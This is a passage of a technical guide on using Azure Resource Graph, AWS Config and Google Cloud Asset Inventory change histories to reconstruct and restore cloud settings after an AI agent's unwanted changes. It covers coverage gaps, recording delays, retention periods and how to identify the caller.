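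The other property is `provisioningState`, which went from "Updating" to "Succeeded". Azure sets this status itself during an update, so there is nothing to restore. A similar sample in *Changes* labels the status change "System" and the tag change "User", so a script could use the label to skip system changes. The newer sample has no such label, so skipping `provisioningState` by name is safer.

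`changesCount` is 0 for creations and deletions. Microsoft explains that listing every property of a new resource would cause too much noise. A script that ignored records with a count of 0 would miss every resource that the agent created or deleted.

### The change tables

Resource Graph arranges the records in tables:

| Table | What changed |
|---|---|
| `resourcechanges` | resources such as virtual machines and storage accounts |
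| `resourcecontainerchanges` | containers, which hold resources or other containers |
| `healthresourcechanges` | health information about resources |

Microsoft's *Understanding the Azure Resource Graph query language* lists the containers as resource groups, subscriptions and management groups. If an agent changed the tags on a resource group, the operator would look in `resourcecontainerchanges`, because `resourcechanges` covers only resources inside the group. The health table may help an operator find when a machine failed, but the settings to restore should be in the other two.

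Azure records some firewall changes in a fourth table, `networkresourcechanges`. The queries in Microsoft's *Track Azure Firewall rule set changes* use it to find changes to the rule collection groups of Azure Firewall, a managed firewall service. *Enhancing Azure Firewall Management with Change Tracking* (SaleemBseeu, 2025) described this tracking as a preview feature. An operator who can't find a firewall rule change in `resourcechanges` should check this table before concluding that Azure didn't record it.

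Queries use Kusto Query Language (KQL), in which each line filters or reshapes the results of the line before. One query can cover many subscriptions without naming individual resources, so the operator can retrieve every change since 14:00 and use the results to list the affected resources.

That list can be incomplete for two reasons. Microsoft's simplest sample query returns five changes without sorting them, so they may not be the latest five. To return the latest, the query has to sort by time before it limits the number of results. The PowerShell command for running queries also searches a default set of subscriptions unless the operator names others, so an empty result may only mean that the query didn't search the subscription where the change was made.

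### The old size of the virtual machine

Suppose the session took place on Azure on 5 October 2026, with times in UTC. The third change was to shrink a virtual machine, here called `web-1`, from the size `Standard_D4s_v5` to `Standard_D2s_v5`. Microsoft provides a query that lists changes in virtual machine size. With a start time added and some columns removed, it looks like this:

```
resourcechanges
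| extend size = properties.changes["properties.hardwareProfile.vmSize"]
| extend changed = todatetime(properties.changeAttributes.timestamp)
| extend machine = tostring(properties.targetResourceId)
| where isnotempty(size)
| where changed >= datetime(2026-10-05T13:55:00Z)
| order by changed asc
| project changed, machine, previousSize = size.previousValue, newSize = size.newValue
```

The `extend` lines give short names to the parts of the record that the query needs. The first `where` line keeps only the records in which the size changed, which removes status changes such as "Updating" to "Succeeded". The last line chooses the columns. With the machine's full ID shortened to its name, the result would be:

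| changed | machine | previousSize | newSize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026-10-05 14:02:10 | web-1 | Standard_D4s_v5 | Standard_D2s_v5 |

The `previousSize` column contains the before-state, and the operator needs no other value to make the machine larger again.

If the agent had resized the machine twice, the query would return two rows, and the operator would need the previous size from the row for the earlier resize. Microsoft's version of the query lists the newest change first, so an operator who copied it and read only the top row would get the wrong size.

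The query would find nothing if the agent had deleted `web-1` and created a smaller machine with the same name. Azure would then have written a deletion record and a creation record, neither of which lists any properties. An operator who gets an empty result for a machine that has clearly shrunk should search for those two change types. The operator can also repeat the original query after five minutes, in case the record hadn't yet arrived.

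### From one property to a whole resource

A difference is well suited to reversing a change to one property. Restoring the size of `web-1` doesn't affect its tags or disks, so any changes colleagues have since made to those remain. The operator should first check that the machine's size still matches `newValue`. If it doesn't, someone has resized the machine again, and restoring the old size would undo their work.

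The record for `web-1` isn't enough to build a second machine like it, because it doesn't include the disks, network interfaces or operating system. If the machine still exists, the operator can read those from its current settings and then work backwards:

settings at 13:59 = current settings, with the previous values from each later record put back, newest record first

Suppose a colleague added an `owner` tag to the machine at 15:10. To reconstruct all of the machine's settings from before the agent's session, the operator starts with the current settings, removes the tag, and then changes the size back to `Standard_D4s_v5`. The result is useful for comparison or for building a copy, but applying it to `web-1` would delete the colleague's tag.

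When several records concern the same property, reversing them from newest to oldest restores the correct value. If the operator reversed the oldest record first, a later record's previous value would overwrite the correct one.

One missing record can make the result wrong, as it can when replaying an audit log. But here the operator starts from complete current settings and only has to go back as far as the agent's session. The method doesn't work for a deleted resource, which has no current settings to start from.

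Microsoft's sample records contain only single values such as a status or a tag. A firewall group has a list of rules, so its records may be harder to read. An operator can check this by adding and removing a harmless rule in a test group and looking at the paths and values that Azure records.

### Values and properties missing from the records

The record may not contain the full old value, even for a property that the agent changed. The `isTruncated` marker is meant to flag shortened values, which are most likely to be long settings such as large blocks of text. A script should never write a shortened value back to a resource, because a partial setting can do more damage than the agent's change.

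Microsoft's sample marks the change from "Updating" to "Succeeded" as shortened, although both words look complete, so it isn't much help in recognising a shortened value. The sample also gives the marker as the text `"true"` rather than as a Boolean. A script that checks only for a Boolean could miss the marker and restore an incomplete setting.

Microsoft says that the list of changes leaves out newly introduced properties, such as those added by a new version of Azure's programming interface. If an agent used the new version to set such a property, the record might omit it, and an operator who reversed every listed change would leave that setting in place. Comparing the resource with a similar one that the agent didn't touch may reveal the setting.

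The change records also omit new tags that have no value. Suppose a company runs a nightly script that deletes every machine tagged `temporary`, and an agent adds that tag to `web-1` without a value. The script would delete `web-1` that night, and the change records wouldn't list the tag. After an agent has edited tags, the operator should therefore check the current tags as well as the records.

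### Full snapshots before and after a change

The snapshot identifiers in a change record may offer a way around these gaps, because a snapshot should contain the whole resource. The record doesn't include the snapshots' contents, but an operator can get them through another interface, `resourceChangeDetails`, which takes the IDs of a resource and a change.

Microsoft's *ResourceChangeData interface* defines the result as a pair of snapshots from before and after the change. According to Microsoft's *ResourceChangeDataAfterSnapshot interface*, only the response from `resourceChangeDetails` includes the snapshots' contents. The timestamps show approximately when Azure detected a modification, so they may not exactly match the time of the agent's call.

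In an example from Microsoft's *Azure Resource Graph* (2018), someone changed a storage account so that it accepted only encrypted connections. The response includes a complete snapshot of the account before and after the change, with its location, encryption settings, network rules, service addresses, storage tier and tags. The snapshots differ only in the property `supportsHttpsTrafficOnly`, which changed from `false` to `true`.

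A snapshot like this would give the operator the account's full state before the change, much like a configuration item in AWS Config. The operator would still need to edit it before using it to restore the account, because the example includes the creation time and provisioning status, which Azure generates and an operator shouldn't set.

In 2026, however, the interface is a poor choice to depend on because it was still in preview in March, under a version dated September 2020. That month, Waghmare (2026) asked in *Azure Resource Graph*, a post on Microsoft's support forum, which parts of the change history were ready for production. A volunteer moderator replied that the `resourcechanges` and `resourcecontainerchanges` tables were generally available. The reply isn't an official commitment from Microsoft, but it supports building an undo procedure around those tables.

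On the same day, Shaybet (2026) reported in *I have server error when query the change analysis service* that a `resourceChangeDetails` request for a newly created key store had returned an internal server error. Shaybet wanted the new resource's settings, which another interface hadn't supplied. A Microsoft support moderator replied that preview interfaces can occasionally fail this way. One failed request for one resource type doesn't show how often the interface fails, but an operator should test the interface on the resource types that matter before relying on it.

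Snapshots may also be available from two other sources. Microsoft's library for the Go programming language includes `ResourcesHistory`, a preview call from 2021 that lists all snapshots of a resource over a chosen period. Microsoft also mentions an interface called `Microsoft.Resources/Snapshots`, which lists the snapshots of a specific resource. If any of these sources works for a company's resources, a program can save the snapshots elsewhere while they are still available. It has to do this before a resource is deleted, because Microsoft doesn't currently support snapshots for deleted resources.

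### The older Change Analysis service

Operators may come across instructions for an older service, Azure Monitor Change Analysis, which Microsoft now calls "classic". It took much of its data from Resource Graph and presented it through a simpler interface. Microsoft scheduled the service's move to Resource Graph for 31 October 2025 and later confirmed in a software release note that the underlying service had been retired (Microsoft, 2026). The name Change Analysis now refers to the Resource Graph version, so a guide to Change Analysis may describe either one.

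The old service also took its own snapshots of settings such as IP rules and connection strings, up to every six hours, and checked web applications' files and environment variables every 30 minutes, according to Microsoft's *Use Change Analysis (classic)*. The replacement doesn't cover changes inside web applications. A company that used the old service to track those changes needs another way to save an application's settings before it lets an agent edit them.

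Scripts that use the old commands, `az change-analysis` and `Get-AzChangeAnalysis`, need to be rewritten as Resource Graph queries. Outdated advice can persist. In Shaybet's case, the moderator's reply, drafted with the help of an AI system, recommended registering `Microsoft.ChangeAnalysis`, the component behind the retired service.

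## Resources and settings that are not recorded

A configuration history can lack the before-state because the provider doesn't support the resource type, because recording was off, or because the record leaves out what the agent changed. On AWS, the DNS record that the agent deleted in the invented session has no history because AWS Config doesn't support its type.

### Unsupported types on AWS

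In May 2026, AWS listed about 620 resource types that AWS Config could record. AWS (2026) announced nine more in June, and *AWS Config adds support for 8 new resource types* (Classmethod, 2026) reported another eight in July. In September, AWS (2026) added 60, bringing the total to roughly 700. The list leaves out unsupported types, so the total doesn't show what share of AWS the service covers. An operator has to check the list for the types that a particular agent can change.

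Four types that an agent could easily change were missing in May:

| Resource | Purpose | Added in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DNS record set | connects a domain name to an address | no |
| Parameter Store parameter | holds a setting or password that programs read while running | no |
| Load balancer listener rule | decides which servers receive a web request | yes |
| Lambda event source mapping | passes messages from a queue or stream to a function | no |

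AWS Config supports hosted zones, which contain a domain's DNS records. But AWS treats a zone and its records as separate resource types, so the zone's configuration item doesn't contain the record that the agent deleted. AWS Config therefore has no before-state for the fourth change in the session, and the operator has to use CloudTrail's entry for the deletion instead.

If the company created the DNS record from a CloudFormation template, AWS Config may still list it. CloudFormation calls the resources from one template a *stack*, and the stack's configuration item lists unsupported resource types in its supplementary configuration. This list could confirm that the record belonged to the stack, but AWS Config doesn't record changes to the DNS record itself.

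When AWS Config adds support for a resource type, it doesn't recover that type's earlier configurations. For example, if an agent changed a listener rule in August 2026, AWS Config has no item from before the change. A recorder that covers all types picks up new ones automatically, but if it is limited to chosen types, someone has to add them. AWS's *Document History* lists nine rounds of new types in 2025, so a selection that nobody has reviewed for a year is probably out of date.

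Some resource types seem to be missing because AWS Config records them in another resource's configuration item. A bucket's policy is in the bucket's item, and a role's inline policy (one that belongs to that role alone) is in the role's item. An operator can find a bucket policy that an agent overwrote by querying `AWS::S3::Bucket`. An empty result for `AWS::S3::BucketPolicy` doesn't mean that the policy wasn't recorded.

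An operator can also wrongly assume that a type is recorded. AWS's reference for configuration items has its own list of type names, which includes cache clusters (`AWS::ElastiCache::CacheCluster`) and log groups (`AWS::Logs::LogGroup`), but neither was on the list of supported types in May. The safest check is to create a resource of that type and look for its configuration item. Classmethod did this with a vector bucket, one of the types added in July, and found an item with the status `ResourceDiscovered`. An operator preparing for an undo should also change a setting and make sure that the old and new values both appear.

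### Types on Google Cloud and Azure

Google Cloud's inventory includes DNS record sets, so a history query should return the last copy of the record the agent deleted in the fourth change.

Google Cloud's *Asset types* lists other types. According to that list, types can be exported, listed, monitored and searched unless an exception is noted, but this statement doesn't mention the history query. In Google Cloud's release notes, the May 2026 entry for new types includes `BatchGetAssetsHistory` among the calls that can return them.

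Azure's change tables cover resources, their containers and Azure Firewall's rule groups, but they don't list the properties of whatever was deleted. If an agent deletes a DNS record, Azure's history can at best show that the record existed, not which address it pointed to. AWS Config and Google's inventory keep earlier copies of a deleted resource if they support its type.

### When AWS Config isn't recording

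AWS Config needs a separate recorder in each region, so an agent whose credentials cover the whole account could change resources in a region where nobody has started one.

A running recorder can also skip some resource types. AWS suggests excluding the types used by short-lived workloads, such as Spot Instances (virtual machines that run on AWS's spare capacity), to avoid extra recording activity. The exclusion applies to the whole type, so a company that excludes `AWS::EC2::Instance` because of its Spot Instances also stops recording its permanent virtual machines. There would then be no record of the earlier size of the machine in the session.

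AWS Config may not record a resource type even when the recorder's settings include it, because AWS lets customers select a type in every region if at least one region supports it. An operator in a newer region should therefore check the list of types supported there.

*Global resources*, which don't belong to any one region, have rules of their own:

| Resource | Where AWS Config can record it |
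|---|---|
| IAM users, groups, roles and customer managed policies | regions that had AWS Config before February 2022 |
| DNS hosted zones and health checks, CloudFront distributions, global web firewall lists, public container repositories | N. Virginia |
| Global Accelerator resources | Oregon |
| Aurora global database clusters | every region with a customer's recorder running |

IAM controls who may do what in an AWS account. Suppose a company runs everything in Zurich and has a recorder only there. Zurich is one of ten regions where AWS Config can't record the four IAM types in the table, so if an agent rewrites a role's permissions, the company has no recorded copy of the earlier ones. It needs a second recorder in an older region. To record CloudFront, which delivers web content from servers near the people viewing it, that recorder must be in N. Virginia.

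The recorder also needs permission to read each resource. In January 2026, AWS added permissions that AWS Config needs for S3 Tables, a storage service for tabular data. A company that wrote its own access role for the recorder would probably have to add them itself. A bucket's own policy can also block the recorder's access. AWS tells customers who aren't receiving change notifications for their buckets to check that the bucket policies allow AWS Config the access it needs. An agent could cause this problem by writing a policy that is too strict. The old policy would still be in the history, but later changes to the bucket might not be.

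Finding a recorder in a region isn't enough either, because it may not be the customer's own. Since November 2024, other AWS services have been able to use *service-linked* recorders, which record the resource types those services need. Service-linked recorders with internal scope don't send their configuration items to the customer's delivery channel.

For resource types that the recorder doesn't cover, AWS Config logs only creations and deletions. It checks for these less often than it does normal recording, so the operator may not see a deletion straight away. For IAM users, groups, roles and policies, it logs creations and deletions only if the recorder covers the type or did so in the past. If a company has never recorded IAM users, AWS Config won't show that an agent created one.

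Google and Azure collect history by default, so an agent can't leave a gap by working in an unusual region.

### When someone stops or deletes the recorder

Stopping a recorder prevents new configuration items but keeps the existing ones. Deleting the recorder doesn't erase them either. A program can still read them with `GetResourceConfigHistory`, but the AWS console won't show them until the customer creates a new recorder.

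An agent could accidentally delete the recorder. Companies often describe their infrastructure in files for a tool such as Terraform, which can also delete everything the files describe. If an agent runs this teardown on the wrong account and the files include the recorder, the tool may delete the recorder along with the servers. Resources deleted after that won't have a `ResourceDeleted` item, but the servers' settings should still be in their earlier items. The delivery bucket is more vulnerable, because its history files and snapshots would be lost if the teardown emptied and deleted it.

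A long gap in recording is worse than one that starts just before the agent's change, because it can also hide changes made by other people. Suppose the recorder stopped on 20 September, a colleague enlarged a virtual machine on 1 October, and an agent shrank it on 5 October. The last item recorded before the agent's change contains the September size. It looks like the state the agent changed, but restoring it would undo the colleague's work.

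The operator should check that recording continued right up to the agent's change. CloudTrail logs the calls that stop and delete a recorder, `StopConfigurationRecorder` and `DeleteConfigurationRecorder`. AWS also records the recorder itself as a resource, `AWS::Config::ConfigurationRecorder`, by default and at no extra charge, so its history may help to show when a gap in recording occurred.

Preventing the gap is easier. The agent's credentials shouldn't allow either call, and the files that describe the recorder and its bucket should be separate from those the agent can apply or tear down.

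### What the records leave out

AWS Config can't record anything that Describe and List calls don't return. For several common types, that excludes the part a customer would miss most:

| Resource | Examples of what the history can contain | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Secrets Manager secret | its encryption key and related function | the password or other secret value |
| Lambda function | its access role and network settings | the program code |
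| DynamoDB table | its keys and capacity settings | the rows |
| Storage bucket | its access policy and lifecycle rules | the files |

If an agent replaces a database password in a secret, the configuration items from before and after may differ only by a date. The configuration item for a Lambda function includes a hash of its code, which shows whether the code changed, but the old code can't be reconstructed from the hash.

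A change to a setting can also destroy data. *Lifecycle rules* set when AWS deletes or moves the files in a bucket. Suppose an agent adds a rule that deletes files after one day, and nobody notices until the weekend. The bucket's earlier item contains the old rules, so an operator can restore them and stop further deletions. The operator has to recover the files already deleted from a backup.

Software inside a virtual machine is a partial exception. If a customer uses AWS Systems Manager to collect an inventory of a machine, AWS Config can record the result. An operator could then see that an agent had removed a package, though reinstalling it might not restore the files the package used.

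Azure's largest gap of this kind is in App Service, which runs customers' web applications. Azure's change history no longer covers these applications' environment variables now that Microsoft has retired the older Change Analysis service. These variables often hold values such as a database address. If an agent overwrites one, the site could stop working, and the change history might contain no record of the cause.

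### A coverage test

Before giving an agent credentials, an operator can estimate how much of its work the history would cover:

1. List every resource type that the credentials allow the agent to change or delete.
2. Mark each type whose full settings the history records in the regions where the agent can work. A test change is the best evidence, and on Azure the test should include a deletion.
3. Calculate the share of types with a mark:

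coverage = marked types ÷ all types on the list

Suppose the credentials allow only the four changes in the session, and that AWS Config is recording all supported types at every change, not once a day. The results would be:

| Change | AWS | Google Cloud | Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing a firewall rule | yes | yes | needs a test |
| Overwriting a bucket's access policy | yes | yes | no |
| Shrinking a virtual machine | yes | yes | yes |
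| Deleting a DNS record | no | yes | no |
| Coverage | 75% | 100% | 25% or 50% |

Azure's entry for the access policy is "no" because Azure usually grants access to storage through separate resources called role assignments. When an agent removes someone's access, it deletes a role assignment, and the deletion record wouldn't list the role or the person who held it. The firewall rule needs a test because Azure's records may not show lists of rules clearly.

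Most agents have broader credentials than this. Suppose the agent on AWS can also edit listener rules, Parameter Store parameters, event source mappings and Lambda functions. AWS Config now records listener rules, but not parameters or mappings. It records a function's settings but not its code, so functions don't count as covered if the agent can upload new code. Coverage falls to four of eight types, or 50%. Before the September additions, it would have been three of eight.

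The percentage gives every type the same weight, even if the company has one load balancer and 3,000 DNS records. The list of unmarked types is more useful for deciding what to do next. For each type, the operator can remove the agent's permission to change it or find another way to save its settings.

### Adding records for unsupported types

On AWS, one other way is to send the missing settings to AWS Config. The service accepts configuration items for *custom resource types*, which a customer defines. For the DNS records, this would work as follows:

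1. The customer chooses a name for the type, such as `Example::DNS::Record`, writes a schema that lists its properties, and registers both with CloudFormation.
2. A program reads the current DNS records from Route 53, AWS's DNS service.
3. For each record, the program calls `PutResourceConfig`, which stores the settings as a configuration item.

In AWS's command-line tool, the last step might look like this for one record:

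```
aws configservice put-resource-config \
    --resource-type Example::DNS::Record \
    --schema-version-id 00000001 \
    --resource-id shop.example.com/A \
    --configuration '{"Name": "shop.example.com", "Type": "A",
                      "TTL": 300, "Values": ["192.0.2.10"]}'
```

If the agent then deletes the record, the operator can look up its address and time to live with `GetResourceConfigHistory`, as for any other resource type. DNS records would count as covered in the coverage test, and AWS would reach 100% for the four changes.

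AWS Config doesn't check a custom item against the real resource, so the item's accuracy depends on the program that sends it and when that program last ran. A program that runs once a night would miss a DNS record that a colleague created in the morning and an agent deleted that afternoon. The program could instead run whenever CloudTrail logs a change to DNS records. It would still need one full run at the start, because records that don't change afterwards would otherwise have no item. After a deletion, the program should call `DeleteResourceConfig`, or the history will still show the record as existing.

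Configuration history works better for restoring settings than passwords, because AWS Config leaves out any property that the schema marks as write-only, and a schema should mark secret values that way. If a schema marked a password as an ordinary property, the password would appear in the history, where anyone who can read configuration items could see it.

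## Recording intervals, delays and retention

Even if a service records a resource, its last record from before an agent's change may already be out of date. A correct record can also expire before anyone looks for it.

A delay in recording the agent's own change usually does little harm. In the invented session, the firewall group had last changed 16 days before the agent removed the rule for port 5432, so AWS Config had already stored the old rules. An operator can read them whether the record of the removal arrives at 14:01 or at 18:00.

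If someone else changed the resource shortly before the agent did, a recording delay can cause a restore to undo their change too. Suppose a colleague had opened port 9090 in the same group at 13:58, and AWS Config hadn't read the group again by 14:00. The last record from before the agent's change would show ports 443 and 5432 but not 9090. An operator who restored it would reopen the database port but also close port 9090.

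### How long records take to arrive

| Service | Usual delay | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| AWS Config, continuous recording | minutes | no upper limit |
| Google Cloud Asset Inventory | minutes | 7 hours for some services, about 36 hours for access policies, up to 7 days for IAM data |
| Azure change records | under 5 minutes | some details arrive before others |

AWS says that AWS Config usually records a change right after detecting it, but "on a best effort basis and can take longer at times". A user reported in the AWS re:Post thread *there is a delay for aws config log to capture the configuration* that clusters deleted on 7 February appeared in AWS Config only on 9 February. The person who replied tried the same thing in a test environment and saw the changes as expected, so a two-day delay is probably unusual.

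Google's exceptions include several services that an agent might well change. According to Google Cloud, the inventory synchronises every seven hours with Cloud SQL (managed databases), Secret Manager and Cloud Run functions, among others, and the change history for these services may be incomplete. Suppose it synchronises at 09:00 and 16:00, a colleague changes a database's settings at 11:00, and an agent changes them again at 14:00. The inventory may never contain the colleague's settings.

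Because of the 36-hour delay for access policies, the history at 16:00 might contain only the old policy for the bucket in the session, even though the agent had overwritten it. This doesn't prove that the policy is unchanged. The old copy is still the right one to restore, unless someone else changed the policy in the 36 hours before the agent did. The `policyDelta` entries in the audit log should show whether that happened.

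Microsoft's *get resource changes* gives a figure of five minutes for Azure. Azure's control plane notifies Resource Graph of each change, and Microsoft says a regular full scan makes up for missed notifications. When fresh data matters, Microsoft's *Azure Resources Graph (ARG) GET/LIST API* recommends falling back on the resource provider, the Azure service that manages the resource. The provider returns only the current settings, so an operator can't use it to find out what they were before the agent's change.

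### Missing steps and stale before-states

Even with continuous recording, AWS records only the latest configuration when a resource changes several times in quick succession. The AWS FAQ for China gives the example of changes "within a span of few minutes", and an agent can easily make several changes in that time.

Suppose a resource goes from state A to B to C within two minutes, and AWS Config stores only A and C. The effect on an undo depends on who made the changes:

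- If the agent made both changes, A is the before-state and a full undo works. The missing B is a problem only for a partial undo. For example, the agent may have been right to close an unused port and wrong to close 5432 a minute later. To keep the first change and reverse the second, the operator has to work out B from the audit log.
- If a colleague made the first change and the agent made the second, the before-state is B, which is missing. Restoring A would also undo the colleague's work.

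The configuration history looks the same whether a person or an agent made the change. The audit log records who made each change, if the agent has its own credentials.

### What daily recording keeps

Since November 2023, AWS customers have been able to choose daily recording, also called periodic recording. This setting produces one configuration item showing a resource's most recent state over a 24-hour period, and only if that state differs from the previous item (AWS, 2023). If a resource changes more than once in that period, the record can miss the intermediate states.

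Here is how that could affect the virtual machine in the session:

1. At the end of Sunday's recording period, AWS Config's latest item shows the machine with 4 processors (A).
2. At 10:00 on Monday, a colleague enlarges it to 8 processors (B).
3. At 14:00, the agent shrinks it to 2 processors (C).
4. At the end of Monday's period, AWS Config records 2 processors.

On Tuesday, the history contains configurations A and C. Restoring A leaves the machine with half the processors it had before the agent's change.

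The history may also omit the agent's change. If someone had noticed the problem at 16:00 and returned the machine to 8 processors, the day's item would show only 8. If they had returned it to 4, AWS Config would have had no difference to record.

A resource that someone creates and deletes between two daily records leaves no configuration item. AWS compared continuous and daily recording in an environment that ran many short jobs. For container services, continuous recording produced 505 items a day and daily recording produced none. If a colleague creates a test database in the morning and an agent deletes it that afternoon, the operator has to look for its settings in the audit log entry for its creation. If the database had existed for months, its last daily item should still be available.

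Some customers who chose daily recording have continuous records without realising it. AWS's *Working with the configuration recorder* explains that if a paid service-linked recorder covers the same resource type continuously, the higher frequency applies, even though the customer's own settings still show daily recording. An operator should therefore check the recorded items before assuming that the intermediate states are missing.

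### Why customers choose daily recording

The usual reason to choose daily over continuous recording is cost. AWS charges $0.003 for each continuous item and $0.012 for each daily one, so daily recording saves money only if each daily item replaces more than four continuous ones. In an example from AWS, 100 virtual machines each produce 10 items in a day. At these prices, continuous recording costs $3.00 for that day and daily recording costs $1.20.

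Continuous recording can be expensive for short-lived resources. cloudonaut's *How to reduce your AWS Config bill for volatile workloads* describes tasks on Fargate, an AWS service that runs containers. Running a task for one minute cost $0.0008, while recording four changes cost $0.012, 15 times as much. The company needed AWS Config for a security audit, so it switched to daily recording and expected to save around $90 a month.

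Switching from continuous to daily recording can also raise the bill. In a second environment, with longer-running resources, AWS counted 4,469 disk items a day under continuous recording and 3,179 under daily recording. At the prices above, the switch would raise the cost of recording disks from $13.41 to $38.15 a day. A firewall group that changes twice a month also costs four times as much to record under the daily setting, and its history is less reliable.

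Many of the billed items aren't useful for undoing changes. In the same environment, about 62% of the continuous items recorded whether resources complied with the company's rules. AWS's *RecordingMode* says customers can't choose daily recording for this type but can exclude it if they don't need accurate compliance reports. Firewall groups produced only 184 items a day, which cost $0.55.

Customers can set the frequency for each resource type. A company that wants daily recording in general can keep continuous recording for the types its agent can change:

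```json
"recordingMode": {
  "recordingFrequency": "DAILY",
  "recordingModeOverrides": [
    {"description": "Types the agent can change",
     "recordingFrequency": "CONTINUOUS",
     "resourceTypes": ["AWS::EC2::SecurityGroup",
                       "AWS::EC2::Instance",
                       "AWS::S3::Bucket"]}
  ]
}
```

AWS allows only one override in this list, so all the exceptions have to go into it together.

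### The chance that the last record is stale

A simple model gives a rough idea of the risk. Suppose people make legitimate changes to a resource at random times, averaging λ per day, the service records the resource's configuration every T days, and an agent changes the resource at a random moment.

If time u has passed since the last record, the chance that nobody has changed the resource in the meantime is e^(−λu). The chance of at least one change, which makes the record stale, is 1 − e^(−λu). The agent is equally likely to act at any point in the interval, so the overall chance is the average over all values of u from 0 to T:

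P = (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ (1 − e^(−λu)) du = 1 − (1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT)

When changes are rare, P is about λT/2, because on average half an interval has passed since the last record.

For continuous recording with a fixed delay d, the record is stale only if someone changed the resource during the time d before the agent's change, which has a chance of 1 − e^(−λd). The table uses a delay of five minutes:

| Legitimate changes per day | Daily recording | Synchronisation every 7 hours | Continuous recording |
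|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% | 1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 | 37% | 13% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 80% | 47% | 1.7% |

P is also the share of items that daily recording avoids, because in an interval continuous recording produces λT items on average and daily recording produces 1 − e^(−λT). Each daily item costs four times as much as a continuous one, so daily recording saves money only if it avoids more than 75% of items. In this model, if daily recording saves money for a resource, the chance that the resource's last record is stale is therefore more than 75%.

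Real item counts can overstate this risk. A firewall group may get new items when its machines change, even if nobody has edited its rules. Short-lived resources also produce many items that an operator will never need when undoing a change.

The model is only an illustration, and its weakest assumption is that people and agents change resources independently. People often call on an agent because something has just changed. Suppose a colleague edits a firewall group at 13:30, connections start to fail, and at 14:00 someone asks an agent to fix them. With daily recording, the last record almost certainly predates the colleague's edit, even if the group normally changes once a year.

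The chance of a stale record also depends on when the agent runs. If it runs a clean-up each night just before the daily record, almost a full day of changes has built up since the last one. At one change per day, the chance is then about 63%, compared with 37% for an agent that acts at random times. If the clean-up runs just after the daily record, the chance is close to zero. The average is still 37% if people and the agent both work only from 9:00 to 17:00, as long as both are equally likely to act at any time in those hours.

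The risk is lower when changes come in bursts. If a team makes five changes within an hour about every five days, the average is still one change per day, but most days have no changes. Counting each burst as one change gives λ = 0.2 and a risk of about 9%.

When repairing a resource, the operator can check the audit log, which should show whether anyone else changed the resource between the last recording time and the agent's first call. With daily recording, the search covers roughly the previous 24 hours, even if the last item is months old, because AWS Config would have written a newer item if the settings had changed on an earlier day. If the log shows no such changes, the last item is very likely the before-state. If there are changes, the operator has to add them to the old settings before restoring anything.

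### How long the records last

The services also differ in how long an operator has to find the before-state. For a change that an agent made on 5 October 2026, these are the approximate deadlines:

| Service | Retention | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| AWS Config, default and maximum | 7 years (2,557 days) | 5 October 2033 |
| AWS Config, minimum | 30 days | 4 November 2026 |
| Google Cloud Asset Inventory | 35 days | 9 November 2026 |
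| Azure change records | 14 days | 19 October 2026 |

AWS keeps a record if it describes a resource's state at any point within the retention period, even if the record itself is older than that. In AWS's example, a resource has records from 10 March, 12 November and 12 December 2017, and the current date is 24 May 2018. With a retention period of 365 days, the March record is still available, although it is more than 14 months old, because it describes the resource's state 365 days earlier. With a period of 30 days, only the December record remains.

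When an agent changes a resource's configuration on AWS, the previous configuration stays available for the full retention period, counted from the change, however old that configuration is. Even if an agent cut the period to the 30-day minimum, the operator would have 30 days to find the settings it had changed.

AWS notes that AWS Config and the delivery bucket have separate retention policies, so copies in the bucket can outlast the items in AWS Config or be deleted before them.

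Google's limit works similarly for resources that rarely change. Google Cloud says its inventory returns the latest status of assets that haven't changed in the past 35 days, so a setting from last year is still there when an agent overwrites it. The operator then has about five weeks to retrieve the old setting.

#### Exports that keep records longer

On Google Cloud, a company can save the inventory's data before it expires. Google Cloud's *Cloud Asset Inventory documentation* mentions exports of all metadata at a chosen time and of the change history over a period. Exporting the change history every four weeks would keep the intermediate states and leave a week to retry a failed export.

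Periodic exports of the full state, like daily recording, lose whatever happened between one export and the next. Suppose a company exports its settings every 30 days, and one resource is legitimately changed every 10 days on average. Once the 35 days have passed, the formula gives a 68% chance that the last export before an agent's change misses an earlier legitimate one. With daily exports, the chance is 5%.

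For Azure, Microsoft suggests using Logic Apps, a service for automated workflows, to run a Resource Graph query and send the results to a store such as Log Analytics. The workflow has to run at least every 14 days. A nightly run that covers the previous two days is safer because it picks up records or details that arrived late. The company can remove the duplicates this creates.

The workflow also needs permission to read every subscription that the agent can change. If it can read only some of them, Microsoft returns results for those without indicating that others are missing. The company might discover the gap only when it needs the missing records, after the originals have expired. A test change in each subscription would reveal the gap sooner.

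Exporting Azure's change records doesn't add any detail, so an exported deletion record still won't contain the deleted resource's settings.

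## Putting a changed setting back

Copying a resource's old settings straight back can cause new damage, because a colleague may have changed the resource after the agent did. The operator has to work out which changes were the agent's, reverse only those, and put the old values into a request that the provider accepts.

### Finding the agent's changes

On Azure, the change record itself can identify the caller. Microsoft describes three fields for this:

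- `changedBy` contains a person's email address or an application's ID.
- `clientType` contains the program that sent the request, such as "Azure Portal". If Azure doesn't know the program, the field contains its application ID.
- `operation` contains the permission that the caller used, such as `microsoft.compute/virtualmachines/write`. The permission doesn't always match the action, so Microsoft recommends using `changeType` to tell creations, updates and deletions apart.

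If the agent has its own application ID, the operator can filter the records by it. But some records contain a placeholder instead:

| Placeholder | Meaning | Where it can appear |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | Azure had information about the client but didn't recognise it | `clientType` |
| Unspecified | Azure had no information about the caller or the client | `changedBy`, `changedByType`, `clientType`, `operation` |
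| System | Azure made a background change that it couldn't link to a user's action | `changedBy`, `changedByType` |

Filtering by the agent's ID would miss changes whose `changedBy` is "Unspecified" or "System", so the operator should list those separately and look for them in the activity log. One of Microsoft's sample queries counts a week's changes by caller and client, and it is a good place to start because it also shows callers the operator didn't think to search for.

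A name in `changedBy` may need checking too. Azure uses "Unspecified" only if the resource's own metadata also has no creator or last modifier, so it apparently falls back on that metadata. The field could therefore sometimes name the person who created the resource instead of the agent that changed it.

An AWS configuration item doesn't contain the caller, and the field that once linked it to CloudTrail is now empty. AWS directs customers to CloudTrail's `LookupEvents` call instead. For the firewall group in the invented session, the search could look like this:

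```
aws cloudtrail lookup-events \
    --lookup-attributes AttributeKey=ResourceName,AttributeValue=sg-0a1b2c3d4e5f60718 \
    --start-time 2026-10-05T13:55:00Z \
    --end-time 2026-10-05T14:05:00Z
```

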